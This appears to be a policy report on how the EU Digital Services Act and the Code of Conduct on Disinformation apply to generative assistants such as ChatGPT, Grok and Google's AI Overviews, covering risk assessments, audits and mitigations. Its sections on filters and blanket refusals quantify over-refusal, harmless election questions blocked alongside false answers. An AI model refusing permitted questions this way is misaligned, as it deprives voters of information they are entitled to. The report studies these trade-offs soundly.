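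The automated checks Google describes have a similar limit. Google says that before generating a summary, it runs the query through classifiers that detect requests for hate speech, sexually explicit material, violent content or information about private individuals. An ordinary question about an election would trigger none of them. The content policies for AI Overviews do cover material that contradicts consensus on public interest topics, but a registration deadline in one Member State is not really a matter of consensus.

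Google accepts some residual risk on Search because it wants users who look for objectionable pages to be able to find them. That is a reasonable defence of listing links, but not of generating a false summary, which nobody was looking for. Google also points out that a search engine can remove content only from its own results, not from the web, but an AI Overview is Google's own text, which it can change or withhold. Google partly acknowledges the difference in its report, where it says it applies stricter policies to features such as highlighted excerpts than to ordinary links, because users may find content more credible when Google presents it that way.

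Google submitted a separate assessment of AI Overviews to the Commission before launching the feature in the EU, as Ferrari reported in *Google’s AI Overviews face EU compliance review under EU’s DSA* (2025), and the Commission was still reviewing compliance in August 2025. By then the feature had been available in a few Member States for months, and by October Google offered it in all of them except France, according to the European Parliament's research service, EPRS (2025). The assessment is a useful precedent for treating generated answers as a feature with a "critical impact" on risk, though Google may have submitted it as a precaution without conceding the legal point.

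The public learned little from it. AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group based in Berlin, called the details "mysterious" and used the DSA's data access rules to ask Google how many people still visit websites after seeing an AI Overview. AI Mode, Google's conversational form of search, appears in the highlights for Search only in the title of a blog post cited in a footnote.

### X, Meta and TikTok

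X (2025) carried out 13 assessments for the same twelve months, including one on elections and civic discourse, and found that its controls reduce most risks to a low or medium level. Under "Design and functionality", X lists posts, Community Notes, Spaces, Communities, X Live and its paid subscription as examples of its features, but not Grok. The public version omits the figure from a sentence on how much of X's enforcement concerned spam and manipulation. X says it assesses features likely to have a critical impact before launching them. The European Commission is investigating, among other questions, whether X did so for Grok (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under Digital Services Act*).

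Meta used a more detailed method in its first published assessment. It scored 122 risks before and after controls, and for each problem area it discussed the limits of its safeguards and possible improvements, according to Tech Policy Press' *Reading the Systemic Risk Assessments for Major Speech Platforms*. Meta published that assessment in 2024, before it launched Meta AI in the EU in March 2025, so the scores do not cover the assistant's use there. Meta could apply the same method to the assistant by scoring invented voting rules and repeated propaganda as separate risks, then testing whether its controls reduced either.

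Ratings outside AI features can also be poorly explained. In its third-year assessment, TikTok rated its residual risk for fundamental rights as "Medium", but ECNL (2026), a European group specialising in civil society law, found no substantive explanation of how it reached that rating. The list of risks also covered only selected rights, and it was unclear which right each risk concerned. Outsiders therefore could not check whether the rating was correct.

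### What the auditors checked

Auditors have access to internal documents and could test the companies' ratings, but in the first round most of them checked procedures instead. Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, reviewed the first audits of all 19 services in that round. The auditors checked whether a company had a documented process for assessing risks, had linked each risk to a measure, and had paperwork that matched the DSA's formal requirements. EY, Deloitte and KPMG carried out 17 of the 19 audits.

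The auditors had some reason for caution, since the DSA contains no benchmark for a good risk assessment. An auditor would have had to decide what a "critical impact" was before concluding that a new feature should have had its own assessment. The auditors of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search instead recommended clearer internal policies on when to carry one out. This approach lets the companies largely define the standard that auditors then judge them by.

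Deloitte's first audit of Bing covered 25 August 2023 to 31 May 2024 (Microsoft, 2024). Its conclusions on Articles 34 and 35 must have been positive, with or without comments, because Albert found negative conclusions only for X and refusals to give an opinion only for AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. In 2024, the Commission also demanded internal documents from Microsoft because it suspected that Bing had breached the DSA over risks such as hallucinations (European Commission, *Commission compels Microsoft to provide information under the Digital Services Act*). The Commission had not found a breach, but its suspicion shows that the favourable audit settled little about Bing's generated answers.

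EY's second audit of Google, which covered June 2024 to May 2025, ended in a negative overall opinion on all five services, including Search. Google's *DSA Audit Implementation Report* (2025) explains that one failure was enough for a negative opinion, and that EY found Google had complied with 331 of 352 obligations, or 94%. The failures included terms of service that were not available in every official language and slow handling of some notices from trusted flaggers. EY's conclusion on risk assessment and mitigation for Search was "positive with comments".

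Those comments concern documentation. EY recommended that Google record enough information for an auditor to repeat its risk ratings, and keep better track of deadlines for new measures. It also wanted the template for assessments of new features to show whether the feature had changed the service's overall risk, and to address the factors in Article 34(2). The last two points matter for AI Overviews because they suggest that Google could complete such an assessment without clearly answering its intended question. Google agreed to change the template.

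None of EY's recommendations on these articles concerns the accuracy of answers. EY may have tested AI Overviews, but an auditor could have written all of these recommendations without asking the service a single question. EY's threshold for a serious failure, an error of more than 5% in its tests, also applies to Google's compliance with its obligations, so it does not mean that EY found 95% of generated answers to be correct.

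A comment from EY may have narrowed Google's risk assessment. One of Google's risk statements covers the risk that an application or service works poorly in some languages or markets, or for some age groups. This could describe an AI Overview that is reliable in German but poor in Estonian. EY asked Google to clarify that the statement referred to applications available on its services, not to the services themselves, and Google reworded it. The reworded statement apparently does not cover the Estonian AI Overview, though others, such as those on civic discourse, may.

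X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, was much more critical. According to Albert, it gave negative conclusions on Articles 34(2) and 35(1) and found basic gaps in how X had assessed its recommender systems, content moderation, advertising and use of data. X claimed to have a separate assessment of data-related risks but did not produce it. It declined to follow FTI's recommendations, citing the Commission's open investigation and uncertainty about what the law required. X then hired another firm, BDO.

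BDO gave no conclusion on the obligations for which the Commission was investigating X. It was following guidance from the European Contact Group, an association of large audit firms, which says the Commission may have evidence the auditor has not seen. Albert suspects that the firms also fear liability if the Commission later contradicts them, and cites the lawyer Daniel Holznagel, who doubts that the DSA allows such refusals. If BDO applies the same guidance to Grok, the Commission's investigation will make an independent conclusion about the assistant less likely, even though it gives outsiders more reason to want one.

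### What the Board and outside reviewers found

The European Board for Digital Services bases its yearly overview of systemic risks largely on these documents. Its first report named the effect of generative AI on online platforms among its key findings, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Digital Services Act report lays out landscape of systemic risks online*. The report also drew on independent research, which can fill some of the gaps. But if providers do not report how often their assistants are wrong, the Board cannot get those figures from them. *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* therefore urges the Board to examine the companies' assessments critically and use more analyses by academics and civil society.

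The second overview (European Board for Digital Services, 2026) is dated 1 July 2026, two months before ChatGPT's designation. It has a separate section on the DSA's role in protecting minors.

Reviewers outside the institutions have found similar weaknesses in both rounds of reports. The Knight-Georgetown Institute, a university research centre, concluded that the first round lacked specifics about data, metrics and methods, and paid too little attention to how a service's design contributes to risk. A year later, two civil society groups, the Civil Liberties Union for Europe (Liberties) and the European Partnership for Democracy (EPD), compared how the two rounds covered elections and civic discourse. EPD reports that the two groups found no meaningful progress, and that companies still mostly attribute the risks to outside actors. Their paper *From First to Second Iteration* calls for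 measurable information and clearer benchmarks.

The habit of blaming outsiders matters more for an assistant than for a social network, where someone other than the company usually wrote the false post. Google's 2025 report also focuses on outsiders when it names generative AI as a reason for higher inherent risk, citing people who use such tools to produce scams and misleading content in bulk. That danger is real, but an assessment that covered nothing else would miss the falsehoods that the provider's own model writes for users who asked in good faith.

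According to a summary by PYMNTS, a business news site, *Platforms Report to EU Regulators Under DSA With an Eye on US Politics* (Bernard, 2025) found that the second round also contained surprisingly little new discussion of generative AI as a whole, except from Google. Companies that did discuss AI tended to connect it with particular abuses, such as apps that create fake nude images, scams and impersonations of public figures. Google's page on AI Overviews was therefore among the fuller treatments of the subject, though it gave no error rate.

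### What OpenAI will have to add

OpenAI has so far had to publish only the transparency reports that the DSA requires of ordinary intermediaries. In these reports, OpenAI has treated ChatGPT as subject to the general obligations for search engines since 2024, according to Vermeulen and Lemoine. Article 15 requires the reports to cover mainly official orders, moderation decisions, complaints and the accuracy of automated moderation. None of these figures would change if ChatGPT gave a thousand voters the wrong deadline and no one complained.

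OpenAI's risk assessment has to go further and cannot simply adapt Google's or Microsoft's. Both companies can argue that users see generated text alongside the ordinary search results, but in ChatGPT the generated answer is the main product. To rate its election risk "low", OpenAI would therefore need evidence about the answers themselves, by language and by topic. It would also have to say whether the rating covered answers that ChatGPT gives without searching the web, because otherwise readers could not tell how much of the service the rating described.

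Vermeulen and Lemoine also raise a risk to media pluralism, which is easy to miss when looking for false statements. Article 34 lists media pluralism among the fundamental rights to assess, so they think OpenAI should examine how ChatGPT's choice of sources affects the visibility of publishers. Lower visibility could also make the assistant less accurate in the long run. If fewer people visit news sites because an assistant has already summarised them, some publishers may cut their reporting, leaving the assistant with fewer reliable pages to retrieve.

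The Commission should have OpenAI's risk assessment early in 2027, but the public may have to wait another year to see it. If the first audit follows the schedule of earlier audits, the auditor will report by about January 2028, and OpenAI will then have until about April to publish the assessment. France elects its president in April 2027, about a year before that deadline.

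## Which platform duties and mitigation measures fit an assistant

If OpenAI finds that ChatGPT misleads voters, Article 35 of the DSA requires the company to reduce the risk but largely lets it choose how. Other articles set more specific duties, such as handling notices of illegal content and giving reasons for removing a post. Most of these apply only to hosting services or online platforms, so a service designated as a very large search engine has fewer of them than one designated as a very large platform, although both are in the DSA's highest tier.

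### Who owes which duty

| Duty | Who owes it | What it presupposes | What it would mean for a generated answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terms of use (Article 14) | All intermediary services | Rules on what users may provide | Clear rules on prompts and fair refusals, but no promise of accuracy |
| Notice and action (Article 16) | Hosting services | A specific illegal item at an exact location | A channel for reporting a defamatory answer, of which the provider can delete only the reported copy |
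| Statement of reasons (Article 17) | Hosting services | A restriction on a user's content or account | Reasons for closing an account, but nothing for a user who received a false answer |
| Complaints (Article 20) | Online platforms | A decision about a notice, a user's content or an account | A way to contest that decision, but not the answer itself |
| Trusted flaggers (Article 22) | Online platforms | Expert notices of illegal content | Priority for reports of illegal answers, but not of lawful errors |
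| Recommender transparency (Article 27) | Online platforms | A system that suggests or ranks information | An explanation of how the assistant selects its sources |
| Option without profiling (Article 38) | VLOPs and VLOSEs | A recommender system | A mode that ignores the user's history when it selects sources |
| Advertising repository (Article 39) | VLOPs and VLOSEs that show advertisements | An advertisement with a known sponsor | A public record of the advertisements beside the answers, but not of the answers |

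As these articles are worded, a service that is only a search engine does not have to follow the rules on notice and action, statements of reasons, complaints, trusted flaggers and recommender system transparency. Article 25's ban on interfaces that deceive or manipulate users and Article 26's requirement to label each advertisement also apply only to online platforms.

ChatGPT may be subject to some of these duties on other grounds. If storing users' prompts makes it a hosting service, Articles 16 and 17 apply. OpenAI already offers a form for Article 16 notices. If public custom GPTs are an online platform, the platform duties apply to them. X is subject to the full set of duties for its social network, where Grok posts public replies.

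### Rights against refusals but not against errors

Article 14 concerns restrictions on "information provided by the recipients of the service". A prompt comes from a recipient, so the article fits an assistant's refusals fairly well. OpenAI has to state in its terms what users may not request. It must also apply those rules objectively and proportionately, with regard for freedom of expression. If ChatGPT summarised every party's programme except one, a voter could object that OpenAI had breached this duty.

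A voter who received a wrong registration deadline has no such argument, because OpenAI restricted nothing. The voter also has no decision to appeal under Articles 17 and 20, which protect users from having their posts wrongly removed but give readers little help against content that is merely false. If ChatGPT counts as a hosting service, someone whose account OpenAI closes for producing fake news reports could demand reasons.

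It is less clear whether a refused prompt requires a statement of reasons. Article 17 covers the removal or demotion of a user's content and the suspension of the service "in whole or in part". A refusal is at most a very brief partial suspension. If the duty did apply, the explanation would have to come from a record of which rule or filter stopped the answer, because the model's own explanation could be fabricated.

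These duties fit better when a user, rather than the model, has supplied the falsehood. If someone publishes a custom GPT with a leaflet that falsely accuses a candidate of fraud, the leaflet can be identified in a notice, OpenAI can delete it, and the uploader can contest the deletion. If the model invented the accusation, there is no leaflet to delete and no uploader to inform.

### Recommender systems and advertisements

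Articles 38 and 39 both name very large search engines in the adopted text, which EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2020)825* (2022) reproduces. Yet Article 3 defines a recommender system as one "used by an online platform" and an advertisement as information "presented by an online platform". Read literally, these definitions mean that a search engine can have neither, so the references to search engines in both articles would have no effect.

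The broader reading is therefore more convincing. It also matches current practice, since the European Board for Digital Services counts advertising repositories among the material that providers of very large platforms and search engines publish. The argument is weaker for Article 27, which refers only to platforms. Article 38 applies "in addition to" Article 27, but that phrase is a weak basis for extending a duty to services that Article 27 does not mention.

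Part of what ChatGPT does looks like a recommender system under this reading, because the definition includes systems that prioritise information in response to a search, and ChatGPT chooses which pages to use and which links to show. The sentences it writes fit less well, because the model composes them instead of ranking existing items. Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A “Very Large Online Search Engine” In The EU* (2026) lists a recommendation option without profiling as a duty only "where applicable", which leaves open whether ChatGPT must offer one.

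For ChatGPT, the option might be a setting that selects sources without regard to earlier conversations. Two voters with different political histories would then be more likely to get the same sources for the same question. The setting would not improve the sources themselves. If an outdated page ranked first for everyone, both voters would still get the deadline from the last election.

The advertising repository fits an assistant more easily. ChatGPT now shows advertisements in 31 European countries, according to Slaughter and May (2026). OpenAI says it labels them, separates them from the answers and does not let them influence those answers. Under Article 39, it will have to publish each advertisement's content and sponsor, when it ran, how OpenAI targeted it and how many people it reached in each Member State. The record must stay public for a year after the advertisement was last shown.

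An advertisement usually has fixed content and a known sponsor, so a platform can archive it. If a company advertised a false cure beside answers about cancer, researchers could find the advertisement in the archive but not the answers, so they could not tell whether ChatGPT had contradicted or supported the claim. Paid mentions inside the answers would be harder to archive, because the model might word each one differently. The archive would then need thousands of versions of one advertisement, or some rule for grouping them.

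### Why a notice does not correct an answer

Notices under Article 16 concern illegal content, so they can't be used to correct an answer that gives the wrong registration deadline, which is ordinarily lawful. A defamatory answer is a better test of whether the notice duty fits an assistant. For example, ChatGPT might tell a voter about a mayoral candidate's fraud conviction that the model has invented, and the candidate might then hear about it from the voter.

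Articles 14 and 17 of the Digital Services Act concern information that users provide, but Article 16 refers simply to illegal content present on the service. If ChatGPT is a hosting service, a notice under Article 16 could arguably concern text that its own model wrote.

The candidate would also have difficulty identifying the item. A notice should contain its exact electronic location, such as a URL, but the answer is in another person's private account. Article 16 also allows additional information suited to the type of content, so the candidate could send a screenshot, the prompt and the time of the conversation. OpenAI might be able to find the answer from those details.

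Deleting the answer would achieve little, because the model would stay the same. If 8% of its answers about the candidate contain the accusation in some form, 8% of its new answers will still contain it after the deletion.

The DSA does not clearly oblige the provider to go further. Under Article 16(3), a notice gives the provider knowledge of "the specific item of information concerned", and Article 8 rules out a general duty to monitor. Article 9 orders from courts and authorities also concern specific items and must help the provider locate them. This is a sensible compromise for a social network, since the provider does not have to search every user's posts for similar claims, but for an assistant it limits the duty to one copy of the claim, which one person has already read.

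Notices work for assistants where a stored item exists. OpenAI can disable the link to a shared chat, and a public reply by Grok has an address on X. Removal stops more readers from seeing that copy, although the model can still produce new ones.

A report of a single answer can also be useful evidence of a fault. The provider can look for the cause, correct it and test whether the correction worked. Testing an assistant requires many questions in varied wording, whereas a moderator can confirm that a post has gone by checking once. If 300 representative questions about the candidate produce no accusation, the true rate is probably below 1%, at the 95% confidence level. The provider would have to repeat the test each time the model changed.

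### How a provider can correct a recurring falsehood

The quickest correction is usually a filter. It can be a list of words or a classifier, and it checks either the prompt before the model answers or the answer before the user sees it. Filtering answers can be more precise, because the filter can check whether the answer contains the accusation, but it needs more computing power and may delay the reply.

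Filters wrongly refuse many questions when defamatory answers are rare. Suppose users ask a million questions about candidates, and 10,000 of them would lead to a defamatory answer. A filter that catches 90% of those and wrongly blocks 2% of the rest would stop 9,000 defamatory answers and 19,800 harmless ones, so more than two in three refusals would be mistakes. The provider can make the filter less sensitive, but more defamatory answers will get through. Blocking a candidate's name would also block questions about other people with that name and about the candidate's policies.

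A provider can also add a standing instruction to the text that the model receives with every conversation. The instruction might tell the model to give a voting deadline only if it has found the date on an electoral authority's website. This requires little work and takes effect almost at once, but models do not always follow instructions. Instructions can also have side effects. In the study by Tsirtsis and colleagues, one of X's guidelines for Grok accounted for much of the measured bias in its explanations about abortion.

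When the falsehood comes from a web page, changing retrieval addresses the cause more directly. The provider can exclude or demote the page, or supply a verified correction whenever the subject comes up. Voters can still ask the question, so this causes fewer refusals than a filter. However, a mistaken exclusion deprives a lawful publisher of readers, and a very short list of approved sources would leave many questions unanswered, especially in languages with few news sites. Changing retrieval also doesn't fix answers that the model gives without searching, or answers that misstate what a good page says.

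Retraining changes the model itself. The most common form is fine-tuning, in which the provider trains the model further on examples of good answers. The correction can then apply to new wordings and to conversations without a search. Retraining is slower, because the provider has to prepare examples, train the model and check that other answers have not become worse. Examples that teach a model to admit ignorance may also lead it to decline questions it would have answered correctly. Researchers have developed methods for editing single facts in a model's parameters, but an edit may fail when the question changes or may alter the model's answers about related facts.

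The right correction therefore depends on the cause. An invented criminal conviction may justify retraining the model, with a filter on answers in the meantime. Retraining is a poor way to correct a voter registration deadline, because the new date will be obsolete by the next election. Retrieving the date from the electoral authority works better, provided that the assistant always searches.

### What Article 35 and the election guidelines recommend

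Article 35(1) lists 11 kinds of measure that a provider's response "may include, where applicable". Several suit an assistant better than the duties on individual items, because they concern how the service works.

The most detailed official advice on applying platform duties and mitigation measures to generative AI concerns elections. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines for providers of Very Large Online Platforms* (2024) appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 26 April 2024, about six weeks before the European Parliament elections. The guidelines list hallucinations as a risk to voters. They also distinguish services that can create deceptive AI content from services that can disseminate it. Nearly all the advice for services that can create it suits an assistant.

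| Measure in Article 35(1) | A version for an assistant | The Commission's advice for elections |
|---|---|---|
| Design and functioning, point (a) | Search before answering any question about voting | Rely where possible on sources such as electoral authorities, and represent cited sources accurately |
| Terms and their enforcement, point (b) | Refuse requests for fabricated election news | Use classifiers and filters to detect prompts that break the terms |
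| Algorithmic systems, point (d) | Measure errors in each language, and rank official pages first for questions about procedure | Test with internal and external experts before release, release in stages and monitor accuracy |
| Information for users, point (i) | Show the sources and how strong the evidence is | Warn of possible errors, suggest authoritative sources and indicate where the text's information came from |
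| Marking, point (k) | Mark realistic generated images, audio and video | Use watermarks, metadata or similar methods to make generated content detectable |

The other six points cover content moderation, advertising, internal processes, trusted flaggers, cooperation through codes and crisis protocols, and the protection of minors. They allow a search engine to adopt some duties that do not otherwise apply to it. For example, OpenAI could give electoral authorities a priority channel for reporting wrong deadlines, even though Article 22 does not bind search engines and covers only illegal content. Following the Code can also count as a mitigation measure.

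The DSA has no accuracy standard. The European Commission's advice on sources and quotations comes close to one, but the Commission only asks providers to "make efforts", as far as is technically feasible, and sets no maximum error rate. It also asks providers to choose their own performance metrics, including for the factual accuracy of answers about elections. A provider could therefore follow the advice, find that 10% of its answers were wrong and have no official limit to compare that with.

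The Commission also recommends that election measures be in place at least one to six months before an electoral period and remain for at least a month afterwards. OpenAI's extra duties begin about three months before the French presidential election, so it could meet the one-month period. To meet the six-month period, it would have had to start before the law required it to. After an election, providers should review how well their measures worked and publish a version of that review. OpenAI's review for ChatGPT could be published well before its first risk assessment.

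Later guidance has gone mainly to national authorities. The European Commission's *DSA Elections Toolkit for Digital Services Coordinators*, first published in February 2025, gives coordinators practical recommendations for their work during elections. It also covers the distribution and use of AI-generated content, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission publishes “toolbox” against online electoral interference*. The Board has since adopted an updated version that reflects the authorities' experience. The Commission had announced the update in the European Democracy Shield, its policy plan for protecting democracy. The toolkit can help a coordinator prepare for an election, but the provider still decides what to change in its assistant.

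### Warnings, sources and marks

A general warning that an assistant can make mistakes is easy to add, but it does not help a voter tell right answers from wrong ones because it appears beside both. A warning based on the evidence for a particular answer is more useful, such as a notice that the assistant found no official page or that the only page giving a date is two years old. But the system can produce such a warning only if it detects that its evidence is poor, and a model may present an invented date with no sign of uncertainty.

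Ranking official sources first works well for questions about voting procedure, where the electoral authority normally has the right date, but less well for political questions. A government is not a neutral source on whether its own election campaign was fair, and an assistant that always preferred official pages would favour those in power. The European Commission therefore recommends official information on how to vote, but also wants users to find election news from a range of trusted media. A provider would need to tell the two kinds of question apart before ranking sources.

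Point (k) covers generated or manipulated images, audio and video that resemble real people, places or events and falsely appear authentic. For a deepfake that deceives people but breaks no law, the main remedy is labelling rather than removal, according to Taylor Wessing's *The EU's high stakes bet on taming deepfakes*. Point (k) does not cover text, such as a written deadline. Marking the text would not help that voter much anyway, because someone who asks ChatGPT already knows that a machine wrote the answer.

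AI-generated images usually deceive people outside the assistant, for example when a fake picture of a candidate stuffing a ballot box reaches a social network. Point (k) requires a mark only on the provider's own interface, but other services can detect watermarks inside the image and metadata in the file. Some providers told the European Board for Digital Services that they had joined the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, which maintains a technical standard for recording a file's origin and any use of generative AI. That metadata helps only if the receiving platform looks for it, and a screenshot can discard it. The AI Act adds a separate marking duty.

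### Whether redirecting and refusing work

The official documents contain little evidence that these measures reduce errors. Article 35(2) requires the European Board for Digital Services to report best practices, but the Board's second report describes what providers say they do without identifying any practice as good or best. Some search engine providers reported prioritizing official channels when users search for election terms, and some social media providers reported blocking certain prompts in their chatbots. The Board did not evaluate whether either measure worked.

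Outside tests offer indirect evidence. Suzgun and colleagues found that web search makes answers about recent news far more accurate, which supports the advice to consult sources. Bing stopped showing AI summaries for queries where they had failed in NPR's test, so a provider can suppress a known failure. That does not show how Bing would handle the same falsehood in a differently worded query.

In NewsGuard's audits, assistants stopped declining questions over the year to August 2025. The share of false answers rose by 17 percentage points, while the share of sound answers rose from 51% to 65%. The questions and models had also changed, so the drop in refusals explains only part of the shift. Still, the figures suggest that the earlier refusals had prevented many sound answers as well as many false ones.

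Whether a refusal helps voters depends on what they do next. Suppose 1,000 voters ask an assistant for a registration deadline, and it would give 900 of them the right date and 100 a wrong one. If it refuses them all and links to the electoral authority, none of them get a wrong date from it. But if only a quarter follow the link, which is the share of ChatGPT users who say they click through to sources, 750 still do not know the deadline. On these figures, refusing is better only if a wrong date does more than 7.5 times as much harm as no date.

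That ratio is not absurd, because a voter without an answer knows that something is missing and can ask elsewhere, while a voter with a wrong date has no reason to look further. Voters who receive only a link also have more reason to click it than those who already have an answer. If 80% followed it, just 200 would remain uninformed, and refusing would be better if a wrong date did more than twice as much harm as no answer. The result also depends on accuracy, so a refusal that makes sense in a language where the assistant makes many errors may be hard to justify in one where it makes few.

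Blanket refusal is harder to justify when it covers all political subjects. Voters, including those who find official websites hard to read, would lose help with comparing party programmes or understanding a ballot paper. Some would turn to sources that are no more reliable. Article 35 requires providers to consider how their measures affect fundamental rights, which include the freedom to receive information. A filter may also block more questions about one candidate than another if more falsehoods circulate about that candidate. The European Commission wants providers to show that their moderation does not affect the equality of candidates.

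Providers could measure these effects with A/B testing, which the Commission recommends. In such a test, a company shows different versions of a feature to randomly chosen groups. One group could receive an ordinary answer about registration, another a link, and a third an answer with the official date at the top. The company could then use a short survey to ask voters what deadline they remembered and whether they had checked it. It should not knowingly leave anyone with a wrong date, so it would have to correct errors at the end of the survey, and well before the deadline.

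An assistant might often avoid choosing between answering and refusing questions about voting procedure by showing a fixed information panel. The Commission suggests such panels for official voting information and notes that national authorities can supply this information for providers to integrate into their services. An assistant could recognise a question about registration and display the authority's date in text that the model cannot alter. Because the panel would be stored and its source known, an authority that found a mistake could have it corrected once for all later voters. The panel would help only with questions that someone had foreseen, and a wrong date would mislead everyone who saw it until it was corrected.

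## The Code of Conduct on Disinformation and what its signatories report

A provider that has to reduce disinformation risks under Article 35 can cite its participation in the Code of Conduct on Disinformation. The Code contains 43 commitments, on subjects from advertising to fact-checking. The signatories agreed on nearly all of the text in June 2022, five months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Google and Microsoft have since added generated answers to search engines covered by the Code, but few of the measures they accepted concern whether those answers are true.

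### How a voluntary code binds

A company joins by telling the Code's Task-force what it does and which commitments it intends to accept. The Commission chairs the Task-force, which includes the signatories, EDMO, media regulators and the EU's diplomatic service. The company lists the measures it accepts for each of its services in a subscription document. If it leaves out a measure as irrelevant to a service, the Code requires it to explain why.

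A signatory has six months from signature to put its measures into practice and one more month to deliver a first report. After that, providers of designated services report every six months and other signatories every year. Most measures require written answers to questions, and many also have indicators that require figures. If OpenAI signed in January 2027, when its extra duties begin, its first report would be due in August, four months after the French presidential election.

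The yearly audit of a designated service also covers the commitments its provider accepted under the Code, but not measures the provider did not sign up to. The provider gives the auditor the benchmarks it uses to check its own compliance; under the Code, these are expected to differ between companies. A signatory can later drop measures after discussing the change with the Task-force and giving reasons, or leave the Code by sending a notice.

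*But did they really?* (Mündges and Park, 2024) states that non-compliance with codes may attract penalties under the DSA, but it can do so only indirectly. If signatories systematically fail to comply, Article 45 allows the Commission and the Board to invite them to take action. To impose a fine, the Commission would have to find a breach of the DSA itself, such as inadequate mitigation under Article 35, though it could use a broken commitment as evidence of that breach.

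A designated provider that declines to sign must still reduce its risks and justify its own measures without the Code as a benchmark. Under recital 104 of the DSA, the Commission may also take into account a provider's refusal of an invitation to join without a proper explanation. Under the same recital, taking part does not in itself prove compliance. OpenAI could therefore stay out if it had good reasons and equally effective measures.

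Declining to join has no such consequence for an assistant below the 45-million-user threshold, because Article 35 does not apply to it. A provider that did join could propose measures suited to its size and use a simpler reporting template, and it would not be subject to an audit under the DSA.

### Who has signed, and for which services

The Code's list of 42 signatories as of 13 February 2025 does not include OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral or xAI, which develops Grok. The European Union's announcement of new reports in March 2026 named Google, Meta, Microsoft and TikTok as examples of the platform companies that had reported. NewsGuard and Democracy Reporting International, which both test assistants, are on the 2025 list and so have seats on the Task-force.

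Companies sign the Code for particular services. Google signed for Search, YouTube and its advertising business, and Microsoft for Bing, LinkedIn and Microsoft Ads. Google did not list the Gemini app, and Microsoft did not list the separate Copilot app. Meta signed for Facebook, Instagram, Messenger and WhatsApp. Its commitments arguably extend to Meta AI inside those apps, but it did not list the stand-alone Meta AI app.

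Grok is outside the Code because X, then called Twitter, left in May 2023. X still has to assess and reduce Grok's risks under the DSA, but it doesn't have to report on them to the Task-force.

Google and LinkedIn stayed in the Code but dropped the fact-checking commitments in January 2025, as the signatories prepared to turn it into a DSA code of conduct, according to Agence Europe's *Major platforms scale back their fact-checking commitments under European Code of Practice*. Google, which dropped them for Search and YouTube, argued that the commitment was not an "appropriate, relevant and practicable" way for the two services to reduce disinformation risks. LinkedIn called the measures disproportionate to its low risk.

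TikTok offered to accept some fact-checking measures if signatories with similar services did the same. YouTube, one of its closest competitors, had already declined. Meta said it would keep evaluating whether the chapter applied to Facebook and Instagram, but warned that it might switch to "community notes", which users write. The companies made these changes a few months before the Code's commitments became subject to audit, so auditors would not examine the measures they had dropped.

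### Fake accounts and AI systems

Commitment 14 requires policies against manipulative behaviour. Most of its examples are things people do with accounts, such as creating fake ones, taking over other people's or buying fake engagement. If someone opened 50 ChatGPT accounts to write posts for a network of fake profiles, OpenAI could apply the commitment by detecting and closing those accounts. But none of the examples covers a model answering a voter's question with an invented registration deadline.

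The commitment is a better fit for propaganda sites that target assistants. The signatories' shared list of manipulative techniques includes deceiving a platform's algorithms, for instance by exploiting "data voids", which are subjects with little or no reliable coverage. Google (2026) reports its measures against spam websites partly under this heading. They include a policy against publishing artificially generated pages in bulk to manipulate search rankings. A network that publishes pages for assistants to retrieve uses much the same technique, and a provider could respond by excluding those pages from retrieval.

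Commitment 15 is the only one specifically about AI systems. It applies to signatories that develop or operate such systems and "disseminate AI-generated and manipulated content through their services", such as deepfakes. These signatories commit to "take into consideration" the AI Act's transparency obligations and its list of prohibited manipulative practices. This is weaker than committing to comply, and the AI Act binds the companies regardless of the Code.

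The Code does not define "disseminate", and the word may also exclude ordinary answers from an assistant. Under the DSA, dissemination to the public does not include an answer that only one person receives. In everyday language, however, a company that sends generated text to millions of people disseminates it. The everyday meaning suits the commitment's purpose better, but a company wanting to avoid the commitment could rely on the DSA's narrower one.

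A company that accepts Commitment 15 doesn't have to check its assistant's answers for errors. Measure 15.1 calls for policies against prohibited manipulation, such as warning users and detecting the content concerned. Measure 15.2 covers the algorithms a company uses to find and moderate forbidden content, and does not mention the model that writes the answers. An invented deadline is a mistake rather than a manipulative practice, so OpenAI could carry out both measures without testing whether ChatGPT gives the right dates. The signatories updated the reference to the AI Act after the Act's adoption but otherwise left the commitment as it was in 2022.

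### Design, provenance and trustworthy sources

Other commitments could do more to reduce an assistant's errors, although they were written for feeds and search results. The table shows which measures Microsoft and Google accept for their search engines.

| Commitment | What it could mean for an assistant | Accepted for Bing | Accepted for Google Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14: manipulative behaviour | Close propagandists' accounts and exclude planted pages | None | All three measures |
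| 15: AI systems | Have policies against manipulation that the AI Act prohibits | None | Both measures |
| 18: safe design | Test before release and limit harmful falsehoods | 18.2 | 18.2 and 18.3 |
| 19: recommender systems | Explain how the assistant selects sources and offer options | Both measures | Both measures |
| 20: provenance | Help people trace the origin of generated images and text | 20.2 | None |
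| 21: fact-checks and labels | Show a relevant fact-check with the answer | None | None |
| 22: trustworthiness of sources | Rate cited sources and display official information | 22.2, 22.3 and 22.7 | 22.7 |
| 23: reports from users | Provide a button for reporting harmful falsehoods | None | Both measures |
| 30–32: work with fact-checkers | Pay fact-checkers and use their findings | None | None |

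The Code's six chapters on advertising, manipulation, users, research and fact-checking contain 99 measures. Microsoft accepts 12 of them for Bing, and Google accepts 22 for Search. Many of the remaining measures concern advertising or the work of fact-checkers, so no search engine could sensibly accept all 99.

Measure 18.1 would probably be the most useful for an assistant. It covers recommender systems that favour authoritative information and other design measures, such as testing before launch. Under its indicator, signatories report an estimate of how well these work. A provider could test how often its assistant gives wrong answers about voting, change the design and report the difference. A company could apply the measure to private answers, even though Commitment 18 is formally about the "viral propagation" of disinformation. Neither Microsoft nor Google accepts the measure for its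 search engine.

Both accept Measure 18.2, which requires policies to limit the spread of harmful false or misleading information. The Code suggests prohibiting such information, ranking it lower or not recommending it. These methods work for web pages, which a search engine can find and demote, but a policy against false information has little effect on generated answers unless the provider can also detect the falsehoods.

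Commitment 19 overlaps with the DSA's rules on recommender systems. Microsoft accepts it for Bing but argues that Bing is not a traditional recommender system, because it shows people only what they ask for. Microsoft publishes the main factors in Bing's ranking and says they apply equally to the generative features. This helps explain why Copilot Search used a particular page, but not why the model misread it.

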